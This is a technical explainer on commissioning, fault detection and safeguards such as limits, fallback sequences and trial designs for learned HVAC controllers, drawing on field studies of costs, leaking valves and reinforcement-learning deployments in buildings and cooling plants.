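*Building Commissioning Costs and Savings Across Three Decades* (2020), by Crowe, Mills and colleagues from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the Building Commissioning Association, analyzed projects in 1,482 North American buildings. The table gives medians, with the range of the middle half of projects in parentheses. Costs are in 2017 dollars and, for existing buildings, include fixing the problems found.

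| | Existing buildings | New buildings |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-building energy saving | 6.4% (3.4–12.4%) | 13% (9–30%) |
| Cost per square metre | $2.84 ($1.60–6.03) | $11.08 ($5.71–23.76) |
| Payback time | 1.7 years (0.8–3.5) | 4.2 years (1.5–10.8) |

The savings figure for new buildings is weak evidence because it comes from only seven projects, while the figure for existing buildings comes from 446. Savings in existing buildings depended on who ran the project, with a median of 5% in ordinary utility programs, 9% in utility programs that added meters and diagnostic software, and 14% in projects outside utility programs. Utilities review savings calculations more consistently, so the 14% may be partly overstated, but the projects outside utility programs also had a broader scope.

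If HVAC uses 40% of a building's energy and nearly all the savings come from HVAC, a 6.4% saving for the building is about 16% of HVAC energy. That is close to the 17% that Savino and colleagues' learned agents saved over Guideline 36 in simulation. An owner whose existing controls have never been properly checked should probably pay for that before paying for a learned policy. Of the 3,695 fixes that Crowe and colleagues counted in two utility programs, 95% were changes to control logic or its settings, such as schedules, setpoints, resets and sequences of operation.

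Commissioning costs more per square metre in small buildings. For existing buildings under 5,000 square metres, the middle half of projects cost $4.58 to $12.23 per square metre, or about $2,300 to $6,200 for an office the size of the one in Turin. In that office, the extracted rules used 179 kWh less than Guideline 36 in July, worth about €45 at €0.25 per kWh. A standard sequence needs commissioning too, so the learned rules add only the cost of the additional tests, but even one more day of an engineer's time would cost as much as many months of savings.

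The projects in the study date from 1984 to 2018, so they are a poor guide to the cost of commissioning a learned policy. Guideline 36 already takes longer to test than older sequences, and the small Minnesota library did not meet its utility's cost-effectiveness threshold.

### Testing the program on a bench

Some of this work can happen outside the building. *Towards Digital and Performance-Based Supervisory HVAC Control Delivery* (Roth, Wetter and colleagues, 2022) separates verification, which tests whether a program matches its specification, from commissioning, which tests how it operates in the field. A manufacturer can verify a program once, and every building that uses it benefits.

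A hardware-in-the-loop test connects a real controller to a computer that simulates the building. The controller runs its normal program on sensor readings from the simulation. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Advanced control sequences and FDD technology* describes an early successful test of this kind on one controller. Pertzborn and Galler add real chillers and air handling equipment, which lets them compare control sequences under identical weather and loads.

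Cheng, Eubanks and colleagues describe automated tests for Guideline 36 in *Fast Lanes and On-Ramps* (2026). A script lists the value of every input and the expected value of every monitored output at each step. Software writes the inputs to the controller, reads its response and marks each output as a pass or a fail. Each group of tests starts by bringing the controller to a known state, which trim-and-respond needs because each setpoint depends on the previous one.

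Statewide Electric ETP's *Automated Guideline 36 Validation*, a project summary from a California utility program, describes a pilot that tested a manufacturer's VAV box program. The team first had to modify the program slightly because some necessary points were missing or could not be overwritten. The initial results looked bad, mostly because of errors in the test, such as points that the team had mapped incorrectly. After corrections, more than 90% of the checks in each group passed. The remaining failures included real departures from the expected response and unresolved problems with the test. A second pilot used an open-source implementation.

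An ASHRAE committee is turning this method into Standard 236, which would give manufacturers a common test for control programs. Blum, Prakash and colleagues (2025) have released *Guideline 36 Conformance Test v2.0*, open-source software to support the effort.

Someone still has to work out the script's expected values from English text. The Control Description Language (CDL) removes much of that work, because a sequence written in CDL is a program. CDL sequences consist of simple blocks, such as one that adds two inputs or one that samples a reading every 30 seconds, with exact rules for connecting them. ASHRAE has taken up CDL as proposed Standard 231P. An engineer can simulate the sequence with a model of the building. If no tool exists to translate the sequence into the controller's language, Roth and colleagues suggest running the CDL version on the building's recorded sensor data and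 comparing its outputs with those of the installed controller.

For the pressure reset, this would give an expected setpoint for every two minutes of operation, instead of for six test steps. The Turin rules could also be written in CDL. A developer could offer the same comparison for a neural network by supplying a reference copy, so exact verification doesn't require readability. But the reference copy would be the network's only specification, and an engineer couldn't read it to judge whether it is good.

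Bench tests do not check the sensors, dampers and chiller in a particular building, so the agent still has to do the point checks and at least some of the functional tests on site.

### Overrides and retuning

Once operators take over, they override settings. Suppose people in the core zone complain of stuffy air and an operator locks that zone's damper fully open. In the Turin rules, rule 1 then applies whenever the supply air is below 13 °C, so the water stays at 11 °C in conditions where rule 3 would have set it to 12.5 °C. The operator can find this by searching the rules for "damper". The neural network also receives the damper's position, but nobody can tell from its weights how it will respond if the damper stays at 100% for a month. With either controller, overrides that expire after a day would limit the damage.

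If an engineer retunes the rules by raising the damper threshold from 68% to 75%, the test needs new readings on either side of 75%, but the other expected values stay the same. The engineer should then check a few days of trends, because different water temperatures affect the supply air and could cause other rules to apply.

| Change | Tests for readable rules | Tests for a neural network |
|---|---|---|
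| New sensor | Point check | Point check |
| One threshold or parameter | Functional test of that rule, then trends | Not applicable, since changing the behavior means retraining |
| Refitted rules or retrained network | Review of the changed rules, then all functional tests | All tests, over the full range of weather |
| New use of the space | Review of schedules and thresholds, then trends | Check that training covered the new use, then trends |

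The last row is easy to forget because the policy has not changed. Roth and colleagues point out that the building and its use change over time even though the sequences don't, and they recommend recommissioning periodically to test whether the sequences are still appropriate.

### An agent retrained twice in a week

An experiment at Syracuse University in early 2025 shows what can go wrong when the use of a space changes. In *Physics-informed Modularized Neural Network for Advanced Building Control by Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Wang and Dong (2025) trained an RL agent to set the supply airflow, outdoor airflow and supply air temperature for a student office. The agent learned in a simulator, a neural network that the researchers had fitted to measurements from the room.

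The students had since moved out, and heat lamps replaced them from January. The lamps gave off less heat than the simulator assumed. On February 11 the system kept cooling the room even though the temperature was still below the upper limit. On March 7 the researchers retrained the simulator and the agent on data recorded after January 15.

Four days later, on March 11, the new agent shut off the cooling on an afternoon when the room was too warm. Its training data covered about a month of winter, and the outdoor temperature that day was much higher than anything in that data. On March 13 the researchers replaced the agent again, with one trained on all their historical data. In the days they show after that, the room stayed close to its upper limit without unnecessary cooling.

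Jiang and colleagues had tested the simulator at several levels of heating and cooling and confirmed that more cooling always lowered the predicted temperature. But an agent can still act wrongly when its simulator responds correctly. A short functional test of the agent would have set the room reading to 25 °C, a degree above the limit, stepped the outdoor reading from −10 to 25 °C, and checked that the agent called for cooling at every step. This test takes seconds on a copy of the agent and would very likely have revealed the fault before March 7, whereas a few days of trends in cold weather would not have.

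An owner should also ask which version of a policy produced a reported saving. Jiang and colleagues report 31.4% less heating and cooling at the coils than a baseline using Guideline 36, but three versions of the agent ran during the experiment. An owner therefore can't tell from this saving how the final version would perform over a year.

Readable rules fitted to the same winter data could have had the same fault. But an engineer comparing the old and new rules might have noticed that none of the new ones covered warm weather, and could have corrected the rule that turned off the cooling, with no need to retrain the controller. Comparing the weights of the old and new networks would not have revealed the omission.

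### Policies that keep learning

Some controllers update themselves every night or every few minutes. An agent can commission such a controller only if the expected command can be worked out from the controller's current settings.

If a learning program adjusts only the trim amount and the response per request in the pressure reset, the formula for the next setpoint stays the same. A test script can read the current parameters, calculate the expected setpoint and compare it with the controller's setpoint, so the same test works after every update. The agent also has to set the allowed range for each parameter and test the pressure control at both ends, because a large response could make the pressure swing up and down. Within that range, the program can keep learning without a new visit from the agent.

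Shieh and Fu's adaptive controller corrects its coefficients every five minutes. An engineer would need a copy of the planner with the current coefficients to calculate an expected command, but can set sensible limits on the coefficients and test the planner at those limits.

No such formula exists for a network that retrains itself every night. The operator could test each new version offline and install it only if it meets an automated set of requirements, such as cooling a warm room at every outdoor temperature. That would be much safer than installing it untested, but the requirements cover only what someone has thought to write down, and no version would last long enough for a seasonal retest. It is more practical to freeze the network, collect data while it runs, and install a retrained version a few times a year as a numbered release that has to pass every test again. The policy then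 doesn't adapt between releases, so the owner loses any savings that nightly learning would have brought.

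## Detect faults while the policy runs

After commissioning, valves start to leak, dampers stick and sensors drift, while the policy keeps issuing commands. Fault detection and diagnostics (FDD) software compares a plant's operating data with expected behavior, flags deviations and suggests causes. Much of that expected behavior comes from the physics of the equipment, so the software can find many faults without information about the policy.

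### Checking an air handler against physics

Researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote 28 rules for finding faults in air handlers. Castro, Schein and colleagues (2003), in *Results from Simulation and Laboratory Testing of Air Handling Unit*, tested them in simulations and on real equipment. At each check, the software follows four steps:

1. Read the commands to the valves and dampers, and infer the operating mode from them.
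2. Select the physical relations that must hold in that mode.
3. Allow for sensor error and for the heat that the fan adds to the air.
4. Flag a fault if a relation still fails.

According to NIST (2006), the rules are simple enough to run inside commercial controllers and need only the data those controllers commonly have. In an addendum to Guideline 36, ASHRAE (2024) lists 15 similar fault conditions for air handlers that serve several zones, with default thresholds taken from NIST's work. The operating state determines which conditions apply.

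| Operating state | Heating valve | Cooling valve | Outdoor air damper | One relation that must hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heating | Open | Shut | Minimum | Supply air is warmer than mixed air |
| Free cooling | Shut | Shut | Partly open | Supply air matches mixed air, apart from fan heat |
| Cooling with full outdoor air | Shut | Open | Fully open | Mixed air matches outdoor air |
| Cooling with minimum outdoor air | Shut | Open | Minimum | The share of outdoor air equals the minimum |
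| Unknown | Any other combination | | | Mixed air is between outdoor and return air in temperature |

The software uses five-minute averages and ignores the first 30 minutes after a mode change, such as from warmup to occupied. A condition must then last another 30 minutes before the operator gets an alarm. ASHRAE chose defaults that miss some real faults because operators who get too many false alarms stop responding to them.

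### A heating valve that leaks

Suppose the air handler in the five-zone office also has a heating coil upstream of its cooling coil, and the heating valve no longer closes fully. On a cool October morning, the controller commands both valves shut and holds the supply air at 14 °C by adjusting only the outdoor air damper. The mixed air is at 8.4 °C, so it warms by 5.6 °C on its way past a heating coil that should be off.

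Guideline 36 allows for an error of 3 °C in the mixed air sensor, because air in the mixing box is uneven, 1 °C in the supply air sensor, and 1 °C of heat from the fan. The limit is

$$\sqrt{3^2 + 1^2} + 1 \approx 4.2\ \text{°C}$$

The square root is less than the sum of the two errors because both sensors are unlikely to be wrong by their full amount in opposite directions at once. The measured rise is above the limit, so after 30 minutes the operator gets an alarm for a temperature rise across an inactive heating coil. The alarm lists a stuck or leaking valve and an error in either sensor as possible causes.

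Two other fault conditions are true that morning, so one leak can produce three alarms. Their lists of causes are longer, but all three include the heating valve and the same two sensors. A technician can close the hand valve on the hot water pipe to test the heating valve. If the temperature rise falls to about 1 °C, the heating valve was leaking.

The fan accounts for 1 °C of the 5.6 °C, and the leak for 4.6 °C. A leak of that size is realistic. Castro and colleagues let a little hot water bypass the heating valve of an air handler at an Iowa test facility and measured how much the coil warmed the air. The last two columns below show the results of applying Guideline 36's formula to their measurements, leaving out fan heat.

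| Leak (L/s) | Airflow (m³/s) | Rise across the coil | With default sensor errors (limit 3.2 °C) | With a 1 °C sensor on each side of the coil (limit 1.4 °C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.032 | 0.80 | 3.1 °C | Missed | Detected |
| 0.032 | 1.61 | 2.1 °C | Missed | Detected |
| 0.044 | 0.80 | 4.6 °C | Detected | Detected |
| 0.044 | 1.62 | 2.8 °C | Missed | Detected |

NIST's original rules are stricter. They allow 1.7 °C for sensor error and 1.1 °C for fan heat, so they would flag all four leaks in free cooling. But in a healthy air handler at the same facility, the supply air was about 2.5 °C warmer than the mixed air, only 0.3 °C below the threshold that would trigger a false alarm.

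The rules still did well in winter. They raised no false alarms in 16 days of normal operation, counting each of the two air handlers separately, and they flagged a fault on all four days with a leaking valve. On one of those four days, though, unstable dampers caused the alarms.

### How cooling hides the leak

In July, Castro and colleagues tested two of the leaks again for a day each, and no rule flagged either. The chilled water valve opened further and kept the supply air at its setpoint. The supply air sensor was downstream of both coils, so its readings didn't show that one coil was heating the air and the other was cooling it again. This effect is called fault masking.

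At an airflow of 0.80 m³/s, a rise of 4.6 °C wastes about 4.4 kW of heat, which the boiler supplies and the chiller then has to remove. Over 22 working days of 13 hours, the chiller has to provide about 1,260 kWh of extra cooling. If it delivers three units of cooling per unit of electricity, it would use 420 kWh, more than twice the 179 kWh that the extracted rules saved in Turin compared with Guideline 36. This assumes that the boiler runs in summer, as it might in a building that reheats air with hot water.

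A controller can mask a fault only until it runs out of cooling capacity. In simulations of the cooling season, Castro and colleagues found that a 10% leak stayed hidden. With a 25% leak, the cooling valve opened fully but the supply air still rose above its setpoint, so the rules flagged the leak.

The simplest way to detect the leak is to put a temperature sensor between the two coils. On a July afternoon with mixed air at 26 °C, that sensor would read 30.6 °C, whatever kind of policy controlled the cooling valve.

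### Learned controllers with faulty sensors

A learned controller can mask a leaking valve in the same way, and may have more ways to do it. The agent in Turin commanded both the coil valve and the chilled water setpoint, so it could respond to warm supply air by opening the valve, cooling the water or both. If its reward heavily penalizes discomfort, training will favor whichever response keeps the rooms comfortable, so the occupants will have no reason to complain.

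The closest experiment involves faulty sensors instead of leaking valves. In *Learning-based Framework for Sensor Fault-Tolerant Building HVAC Control with Model-assisted Learning*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2021) simulated one-zone and four-zone buildings during August in Riverside, California. At each simulated minute, with a set probability, they replaced a zone's temperature reading with a random value between 10 and 40 °C.

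When 80% of readings were wrong, an ordinary RL controller left the four zones outside the comfort range of 19 to 24 °C for 36% to 60% of the time. Energy costs fell by 27%, so an owner who looked only at the bills would have missed the problem.

Xu and colleagues then added two neural networks. One predicts the current temperature from recent readings and commands, and the other chooses between that prediction and the sensor's reading. With both networks, no zone was outside the comfort range more than about 4% of the time. The energy cost was up to 25% higher than with the same design and no faults. The design did less well when each fault lasted several minutes. In the worst case, one zone was outside the range 18% of the time, compared with 43% for the ordinary controller.

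An owner would expect comfortable rooms and a higher energy bill when a controller masks a fault. But Xu and colleagues did not run FDD software alongside the controller, so their results don't show whether the faults would have gone undetected. Readings that jump by 20 °C in a minute are also much easier to detect than a sensor that drifts by 1 °C in a year. So the direct measurement of masking here comes from a conventional controller, and the reason to expect masking from a learned one is that the same physics applies.

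Fault-tolerant control can work around a fault without hiding it. In this design, the second network already accepts or rejects each sensor's readings. The BAS could record those results and alert the operator when the network has rejected the west zone's sensor for most of a day. An owner buying such a controller should ask for that record.

### How common faults are

*Empirical Analysis of the Prevalence of HVAC Faults in Commercial Buildings* (Crowe, Chen and colleagues, 2023) provides the largest count. Researchers from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, Pacific Northwest National Laboratory and the University of Nebraska collected fault reports from six FDD companies and one large building owner. The reports covered 3,660 air handlers and 53,865 terminal units (the class of equipment that includes VAV boxes), usually for at least a year.

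On an average day, 40% of the air handlers and 30% of the terminal units had at least one reported fault. Each month, an air handler averaged three different faults and a terminal unit averaged one. At those rates, an office with one air handler and five VAV terminal units would have about eight faults a month. The average building in the study had 245, which is more than many operators have time to investigate.

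The most common fault on air handlers was a supply air temperature that did not match its setpoint, which 55% of them had at least once. The software reported cooling valve faults on 35% and heating valve faults on 22%. The true share with leaking heating valves could be higher, because some leaks may be masked.

These are counts of alarms, and Crowe and colleagues did not measure how many were false. FDD companies also use different thresholds, and a fault that lasted one hour counts for the whole day. Early results from site visits suggested that the data were generally accurate. The sample mostly covers buildings whose owners pay for FDD and may maintain their equipment better than average, so it is not representative.

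Estimates of the wasted energy are rougher. Chen (2025) repeats an earlier estimate that commercial buildings waste 15% to 30% of their energy through faults, poor maintenance and poor control. Crowe and colleagues cite a 2018 simulation study by Fernandez, Katipamula and colleagues at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, which found that better operation could cut energy use by 29% in inefficient buildings. Both figures include more than equipment faults, so fault detection and diagnosis (FDD) alone is unlikely to save that much.

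### What FDD users save

*Building Analytics Tool Deployment at Scale* (Lin, Kramer and colleagues, 2022) reports that 18 organizations using FDD in 509 buildings had reduced whole-building energy use by a median of 9% by the second year, with a range of 1% to 28%. An earlier paper from the same group, *Building fault detection and diagnostics* (Lin, Kramer and Granderson), reports a median of 8% for 26 organizations and 550 buildings. The two samples probably overlap, so their agreement is weak confirmation.

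The software itself probably saves less than 9%. Most organizations compared energy use before and after installation, some without correcting for the weather, and the savings include those from any other energy projects they carried out in the meantime. All the organizations had joined a voluntary campaign that offered technical help and public recognition. The first-year median was 6%, but that figure covers 28 organizations, so part of the increase to 9% may come from the change in the sample.

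FDD software saves energy only if someone acts on the alarms. In a typical building, staff spent 96 hours a year using the software and following up on its findings. At the $125 an hour that Lin and colleagues assume for labor, that time costs $12,000 a year, more than three times the median software fee of $3,500. The median building with FDD had a floor area of about 14,000 square metres. A small office would need far less staff time, but it would also save far less energy.

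Owners should also look for faults before they install a new policy. Deshpande and colleagues, who collected the field results for Guideline 36, warn that some faults may prevent its sequences from working at all and that widespread sensor drift will reduce the savings. *Advanced control sequences and FDD technology* recommends combining advanced sequences with fault detection and diagnostics so that savings last. Existing faults can harm a learned policy even more, because a developer may train it on the building's faulty data.

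### What a readable policy adds

The 15 fault conditions in Guideline 36 differ in how much they require from the controller.

| Information required | Number of conditions | Example of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Temperatures only | 2 | Mixed air is colder than both outdoor and return air |
| Valve and damper commands | 7 | Air warms across a heating coil that should be off |
| Setpoints | 6 | Supply air is too warm although the cooling valve is fully open |

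None of these fault detection tools requires the rules behind the commands. A neural network that sends its commands through the BAS provides the same information as a decision tree, so most of the tools work with either. An owner should therefore require any learned controller to record its commands and setpoints, even if nobody can read its policy.

Direct control makes faults harder to detect, even when the rules are readable. The agents that Savino and colleagues trained choose no setpoint for duct pressure or supply air temperature, so five of the six conditions in the last row have no setpoint to compare measurements with. The sixth uses the minimum for outdoor air, which the building needs under any controller. An engineer could substitute fixed limits, for example by flagging supply air above 18 °C when the valve is fully open, but if the controller normally keeps the air at 14 °C,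 only a severe fault would trigger an alarm.

A learned policy can also keep the software from detecting faults by combining commands in unusual ways. Suppose the Turin policy opens the cooling valve while the outdoor air damper is half open. A standard sequence would fully open the damper or leave it at its minimum before using the cooling valve, so Guideline 36 classifies this combination as "unknown" and checks only 4 of its 15 conditions. If the policy spends most of the summer in this state, a leaking heating valve could go unnoticed even with a sensor between the coils. The engineer can fix this by making the check for that leak depend only on the heating valve's command.

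NIST's rules treat the same combination as a fault in itself because it usually wastes energy. With outdoor air at 20 °C, return air at 25 °C and a supply air target of 13 °C, the coil has to cool the air by 7 °C if the damper is fully open. If the damper is half open, the mixed air is at 22.5 °C and the coil has to cool it by 9.5 °C, or 36% more.

Someone then has to decide whether the policy or the alarm is wrong, and readability helps most with this decision. With the extracted rules, an engineer can find the damper rule and the valve rule that apply together and see which readings lead to them. If the rules use less outdoor air on humid days, the combination may be deliberate. But the Turin rules do not use humidity, so it cannot be the reason, and the engineer should test a different damper position in the simulator. With a neural network, the engineer can log how often the combination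 occurs and in what weather, but has to guess why.

Faults in control logic raise the same question. Crowe and colleagues identify six air handler faults that are both common and persistent:

- supply air temperature setpoint;
- duct pressure setpoint;
- economizer sequence;
- supply air temperature sensor;
- coil valve;
- airflow sensor.

The first three can come from bad logic, although a temperature that misses its setpoint can also have a mechanical cause. To detect a bad command, the software needs a correct command to compare it with. Comparing commands with those of a reference copy of the policy, as in commissioning, reveals overrides and unauthorized edits but not mistakes in the policy itself.

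The agent that Jiang and colleagues ran at Syracuse University shut off the cooling in a room that was already too warm. A rule that checks for this combination could have raised an alarm within half an hour. Engineers would also have been able to tell from the recorded command that the agent was at fault and not a stuck valve. Neither the alarm nor the diagnosis requires a readable policy, though readable rules would have been quicker to correct afterward.

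Readable rules provide one more clue to faults, because the BAS can count how often each one applies. In the Turin office, for example, a fault that warmed the supply air past 13 °C would make rule 3 for chilled water apply less often and rules 5 and 6 more often. Hot weather could have the same effect, so a change in the counts is a reason to investigate but not proof of a fault.

### Predicting what the equipment should do

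If there is no sensor between the coils, a model can help find a hidden leak. Castro and colleagues suggest predicting the supply air temperature from the mixed air temperature, the chilled water conditions and the cooling valve command. The software flags a fault when the measured temperature differs too much from the prediction. The model describes the coil and takes the command as an input, so it works with a black-box policy and remains valid when the developer retrains the network.

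Supply air temperature can be a weak signal, however. Suppose the mixed air is at 26 °C, the chilled water is at 11 °C, and the cooling coil brings the air 85% of the way to the water temperature. Leaving out fan heat, the model predicts supply air at

$$26 - 0.85 \times (26 - 11) \approx 13.3\ \text{°C}$$

With the leak, the air enters the cooling coil at 30.6 °C and leaves it at 13.9 °C. The difference from the prediction is less than 0.7 °C, which is smaller than the error Guideline 36 allows for the supply air sensor alone.

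The heat that the chilled water removes is a stronger signal, if the building meters it. At an airflow of 0.80 m³/s, cooling the air from 26 to 13.9 °C should take about 12 kW, but with the leak it takes about 16 kW. Humid weather can cause a similar increase. If the mixed air is at 60% relative humidity, condensing its excess moisture adds roughly 6 kW. A model that leaves out humidity would raise an alarm on every humid day, even if the heating valve weren't leaking.

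Even a good model makes random errors. If they follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5 kW and the software raises an alarm at 3 kW, about 2% of checks on a healthy air handler would exceed the limit by chance. With 26 checks a day, that is about one false alarm every two days per air handler, or about 18 a day in a building with 30. Averaging the errors over a day would remove most of these false alarms, but it would not help with a lasting error, such as a humidity sensor that reads too low.

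The model can also learn a fault as normal. If the heating valve was already leaking when the developer collected the training data, the model will predict 16 kW and the software will never flag the leak. Many air handlers have a reported fault on any given day, so someone should check the valves and sensors before the developer collects that data.

Models can also detect sensor faults. Xu and colleagues cite two such designs. Yang and colleagues use a statistical model to detect a constant error in the supply air sensor, and Wang and colleagues use a neural network to detect and correct errors in outdoor airflow readings.

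Some products may instead learn the building's usual pattern of energy use and flag anything unusual. This suits a black-box policy less well, because retraining the network changes the pattern. The operator would get alarms after every update until the software had learned the new pattern. If a valve began to leak during the weeks of relearning, the software could treat the leak as normal.

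## Deploy a policy that cannot be read: limits, fallback and trial periods

Most fault detection doesn't require a readable policy, and neither do several other safeguards. An owner can restrict what the network may command, keep a written sequence ready to take over, and measure energy use and comfort while the network runs. If these safeguards are enough, the owner can keep all of the network's savings even though no one can read its policy.

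The network should be limited to supervisory control, which Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues list as one of four ways to combine RL with ordinary feedback loops. The plant also keeps its interlocks, which stop equipment regardless of the setpoint. For example, a freeze thermostat stops the fan and closes the outdoor air dampers when the air near a coil is close to 0 °C.

### A setpoint between 12 and 18 °C

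Suppose a network in the five-zone office chooses a supply air temperature setpoint every 15 minutes and controls nothing else. The owner limits the setpoint to between 12 and 18 °C. In the Turin study, the agent could leave this range and was only penalized for doing so. Here the limits are hard, as they are for the simulated five-zone building in *Grid-Interactive Multi-Zone Building Control Using Reinforcement Learning with Global-Local Policy Search* (Zhang, Chintala and colleagues, 2021).

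At 2 p.m. the setpoint is 14 °C and the network requests 19 °C. A separate program, which training cannot change, handles the request in three steps:

1. It cuts the request to the upper bound, 18 °C.
2. It limits the change to 0.5 °C per decision, which gives 14.5 °C.
3. It checks whether 14.5 °C is likely to keep the rooms comfortable. Ten models predict the highest room temperature in the next hour, with an average of 24.6 °C and a standard deviation of 0.3 °C. The sum of the two, 24.9 °C, is below the comfort limit of 25 °C, so the program sends 14.5 °C to the BAS.

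If the standard deviation were 0.6 °C, the sum would be 25.2 °C and the program would keep the setpoint at 14 °C. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a check of this kind. It uses ten networks that have the same design but start from different random weights. Their predictions tend to differ in situations that are rare in the training data. However, if a faulty sensor has corrupted the data, all ten may make the same wrong prediction.

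*From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) uses similar limits in a hotel system that commands chilled water valves directly. A valve may move by at most 10 percentage points every five minutes, measured from the last command it received, whichever controller sent it. This prevents a jump when a different controller takes over.

The BAS should record both the network's output and the command the equipment receives. Otherwise, if the network keeps learning, its training data could pair the effects of 14.5 °C air with an output of 19 °C. *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025), which covers a month-long trial in a house, recommends leaving mismatched records out of the training data.

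### What the limits leave

| Possible harm | Do the safeguards prevent it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Supply air setpoint of 5 °C or 30 °C | Yes | Both are out of bounds |
| Setpoint that jumps by several degrees | Yes | The rate limit allows 0.5 °C per decision |
| Too little outdoor air | Yes, if the existing controls work | The network does not control ventilation |
| Frozen coil | Yes, if the interlock works | The freeze thermostat overrides any setpoint |
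| Overheated rooms | Partly | The predictions may be wrong |
| Damp rooms | No | Air at 18 °C can carry too much moisture |
| Wasted energy | No | Any setpoint in the range can be wasteful on some days |

Suppose it is 18 °C outdoors and the VAV boxes, which have electric reheat coils, supply a total of 0.5 m³/s, the minimum for ventilation. The network keeps the supply air at 12 °C when 16 °C would be cold enough. Warming a cubic metre of air by 1 °C takes about 1.2 kJ, so the reheat coils have to add

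$$1.2 \times 0.5 \times (16 - 12) = 2.4\ \text{kW}$$

The cooling coil also has to remove an extra 2.4 kW. Over a 13-hour day, this wastes 31 kWh on reheat and, if the chiller delivers three units of cooling per unit of electricity, another 10 kWh on cooling. Five days of this would waste more electricity than the 179 kWh that the extracted rules saved in July in the Turin simulation. The rooms would stay comfortable and every command would be within bounds.

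Cooling with air that is too warm can also waste energy on a hot day. Air at 18 °C warms by only 6 °C to reach a room temperature of 24 °C, compared with 11 °C for air at 13 °C, so the fan has to move 1.8 times as much air for the same cooling. In the model that Zhang and colleagues use, fan power grows with the cube of the airflow, so the fan would draw about six times as much power. The chiller would use less energy, but the saving might not offset the extra energy used by the fan.

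The owner can reduce the humidity risk by lowering the upper bound to 14.5 °C whenever the return air is above 60% relative humidity. This gives up some savings on damp days and adds a readable rule. The owner will need another rule for each new harm that someone identifies. Luo and colleagues ended up with 59 constraints on commands and 24 on sensor readings. Their building managers could easily recognize an unacceptable situation but found it hard to list all of them in advance. Sometimes the constraints conflicted and left no permitted command. Engineers still have a good deal of logic to audit when the limits around a network are this complicated.

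### Handing control back

In Luo and colleagues' trials, the plant's written sequence controlled the plant by default, and an operator had to flip a switch to let the network take over. Control returned to the sequence automatically if the network violated a constraint by more than a set tolerance or found no permitted command. People at either company could also end the network's control at any time. In each case, someone had to flip the switch again by hand before the network could resume control.

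For the office, Guideline 36 could be the fallback. It might take over when:

- an occupied zone stays above 25.5 °C for 30 minutes;
- the return air stays above 65% relative humidity for two hours;
- the network or a required sensor stops sending data;
- the outdoor temperature is more than 2 °C outside the range in the training data;
- an operator asks for it.

The fallback should start from the current setpoint and obey the same rate limit so that the setpoint doesn't jump. The condition on outdoor temperature would probably have stopped the retrained agent at Syracuse University before it shut off the cooling.

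The thresholds matter as much as the list. Ali and colleagues automatically remove a network from control when it violates comfort limits 60% of the time. Their definition of a violation may be strict, since the conventional control had violations 57% of the time in one of their simulations, so the threshold may be less lenient than it sounds. An owner should base the threshold on how often the fallback violates the limits in the same rooms.

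Before giving a network control, the owner can run it in shadow mode. The old controls keep running the plant while the network records the commands it would have sent. Ali and colleagues have done this with 104 units at a hotel since September 2026. They found that the network tended to command fully open or fully closed valves on a type of unit it had never trained on. Shadow mode can reveal such behavior safely, but it can't show how much energy the commands would save.

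### Alternating-day trials

To measure savings, Luo and colleagues alternated daily between the network and the written sequence for three months at each of two sites. They discarded the first two hours after each switch. They grouped the remaining hours by outdoor temperature and cooling load, compared the two controllers only within each group, and averaged the differences, weighting each group by the time spent in it.

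The mix of weather and loads during a trial affects the measured saving. Suppose a network saves 16% in cool weather, when the plant draws 100 kW under the sequence, and 4% in hot weather, when it draws 300 kW. If 70% of the trial hours are cool, the total saving is 9%. Over a year in which only 40% of the hours are cool, it would be 6%. The actual trials took place between the hot and cold seasons, and the network saved more in cool weather and at low loads, so the annual savings could have been smaller than the measured ones.

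Alternating days also works poorly when a building stores heat. Suppose a day under the written sequence normally takes 500 kWh. The network uses 480 kWh but leaves the concrete warm, and the sequence needs 520 kWh the next day to remove the heat. The trial would show a saving of 8%, although the two days together used as much energy as two normal ones. Alternating weekly would reduce this error.

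Heat that moves between rooms causes a similar error. In an example from *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings*, an advanced controller runs a quarter of a building and seems to cut that part's heating cost by 18%, but the cost for the whole building falls by only 1.5%.

Small savings take a long time to measure. One method compares metered energy with a model's prediction of what the old controls would have used. With this method, Ali and colleagues expect to need about four weeks to measure a 10% saving to within half its size, and about four months for a 5% saving, both at a confidence level of only 68%. Halving the saving quadruples the time needed, so a 2.5% saving would take about 16 months.

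Many published trials fall short of these standards. In *Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning*, Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues (2025) reviewed 104 papers on field tests and judged that 71% used methods that may give unreliable results. In the rest, cost savings in commercial buildings averaged 13%, with longer tests given more weight. The reviewers recommend testing for at least a week, and ideally a month or more.

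### Google's data centers and two commercial cooling plants

*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes an early large deployment at Google, where neural networks chose cooling commands every five minutes from thousands of sensor readings. The system discarded commands in which it had low confidence, then checked the rest against limits set by the operators. The local controls checked the commands again on arrival. Google also restricted the system to a narrower operating range than it could have allowed, accepting smaller savings in return for safety.

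Over nine months, the improvement in energy used per unit of cooling grew from 12% to about 30%. The company reported these figures itself and compared them with past performance, so changes in weather, computing load or equipment may account for part of the improvement. The system's commands came from neural networks, but *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count it as confirmed RL because it found no public primary source that settles whether it was. Luo and colleagues, some of whom worked at Google and DeepMind, describe their own RL algorithm as similar to Google's.

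The trials by Luo and colleagues are better evidence for ordinary buildings. The network cut energy use by 9% at a university cooling plant and by 13% at a plant serving shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. The team had tuned the written sequences beforehand, so the savings did not come from fixing bad controls. The network also kept sensor readings within their limits about as often as the sequences did. However, the people who evaluated the system had helped build it, and they fixed software problems during the trials.

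Written rules chose how many chillers to run, because chillers should not switch on and off more than once every two hours. The network mainly chose setpoints and the number of pumps and cooling towers. Some of the savings came from making the water from the cooling towers colder, which used more power in the towers but less in the chillers. The researchers found this pattern in the recorded commands without being able to read the policy.

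### Public evaluations of commercial products

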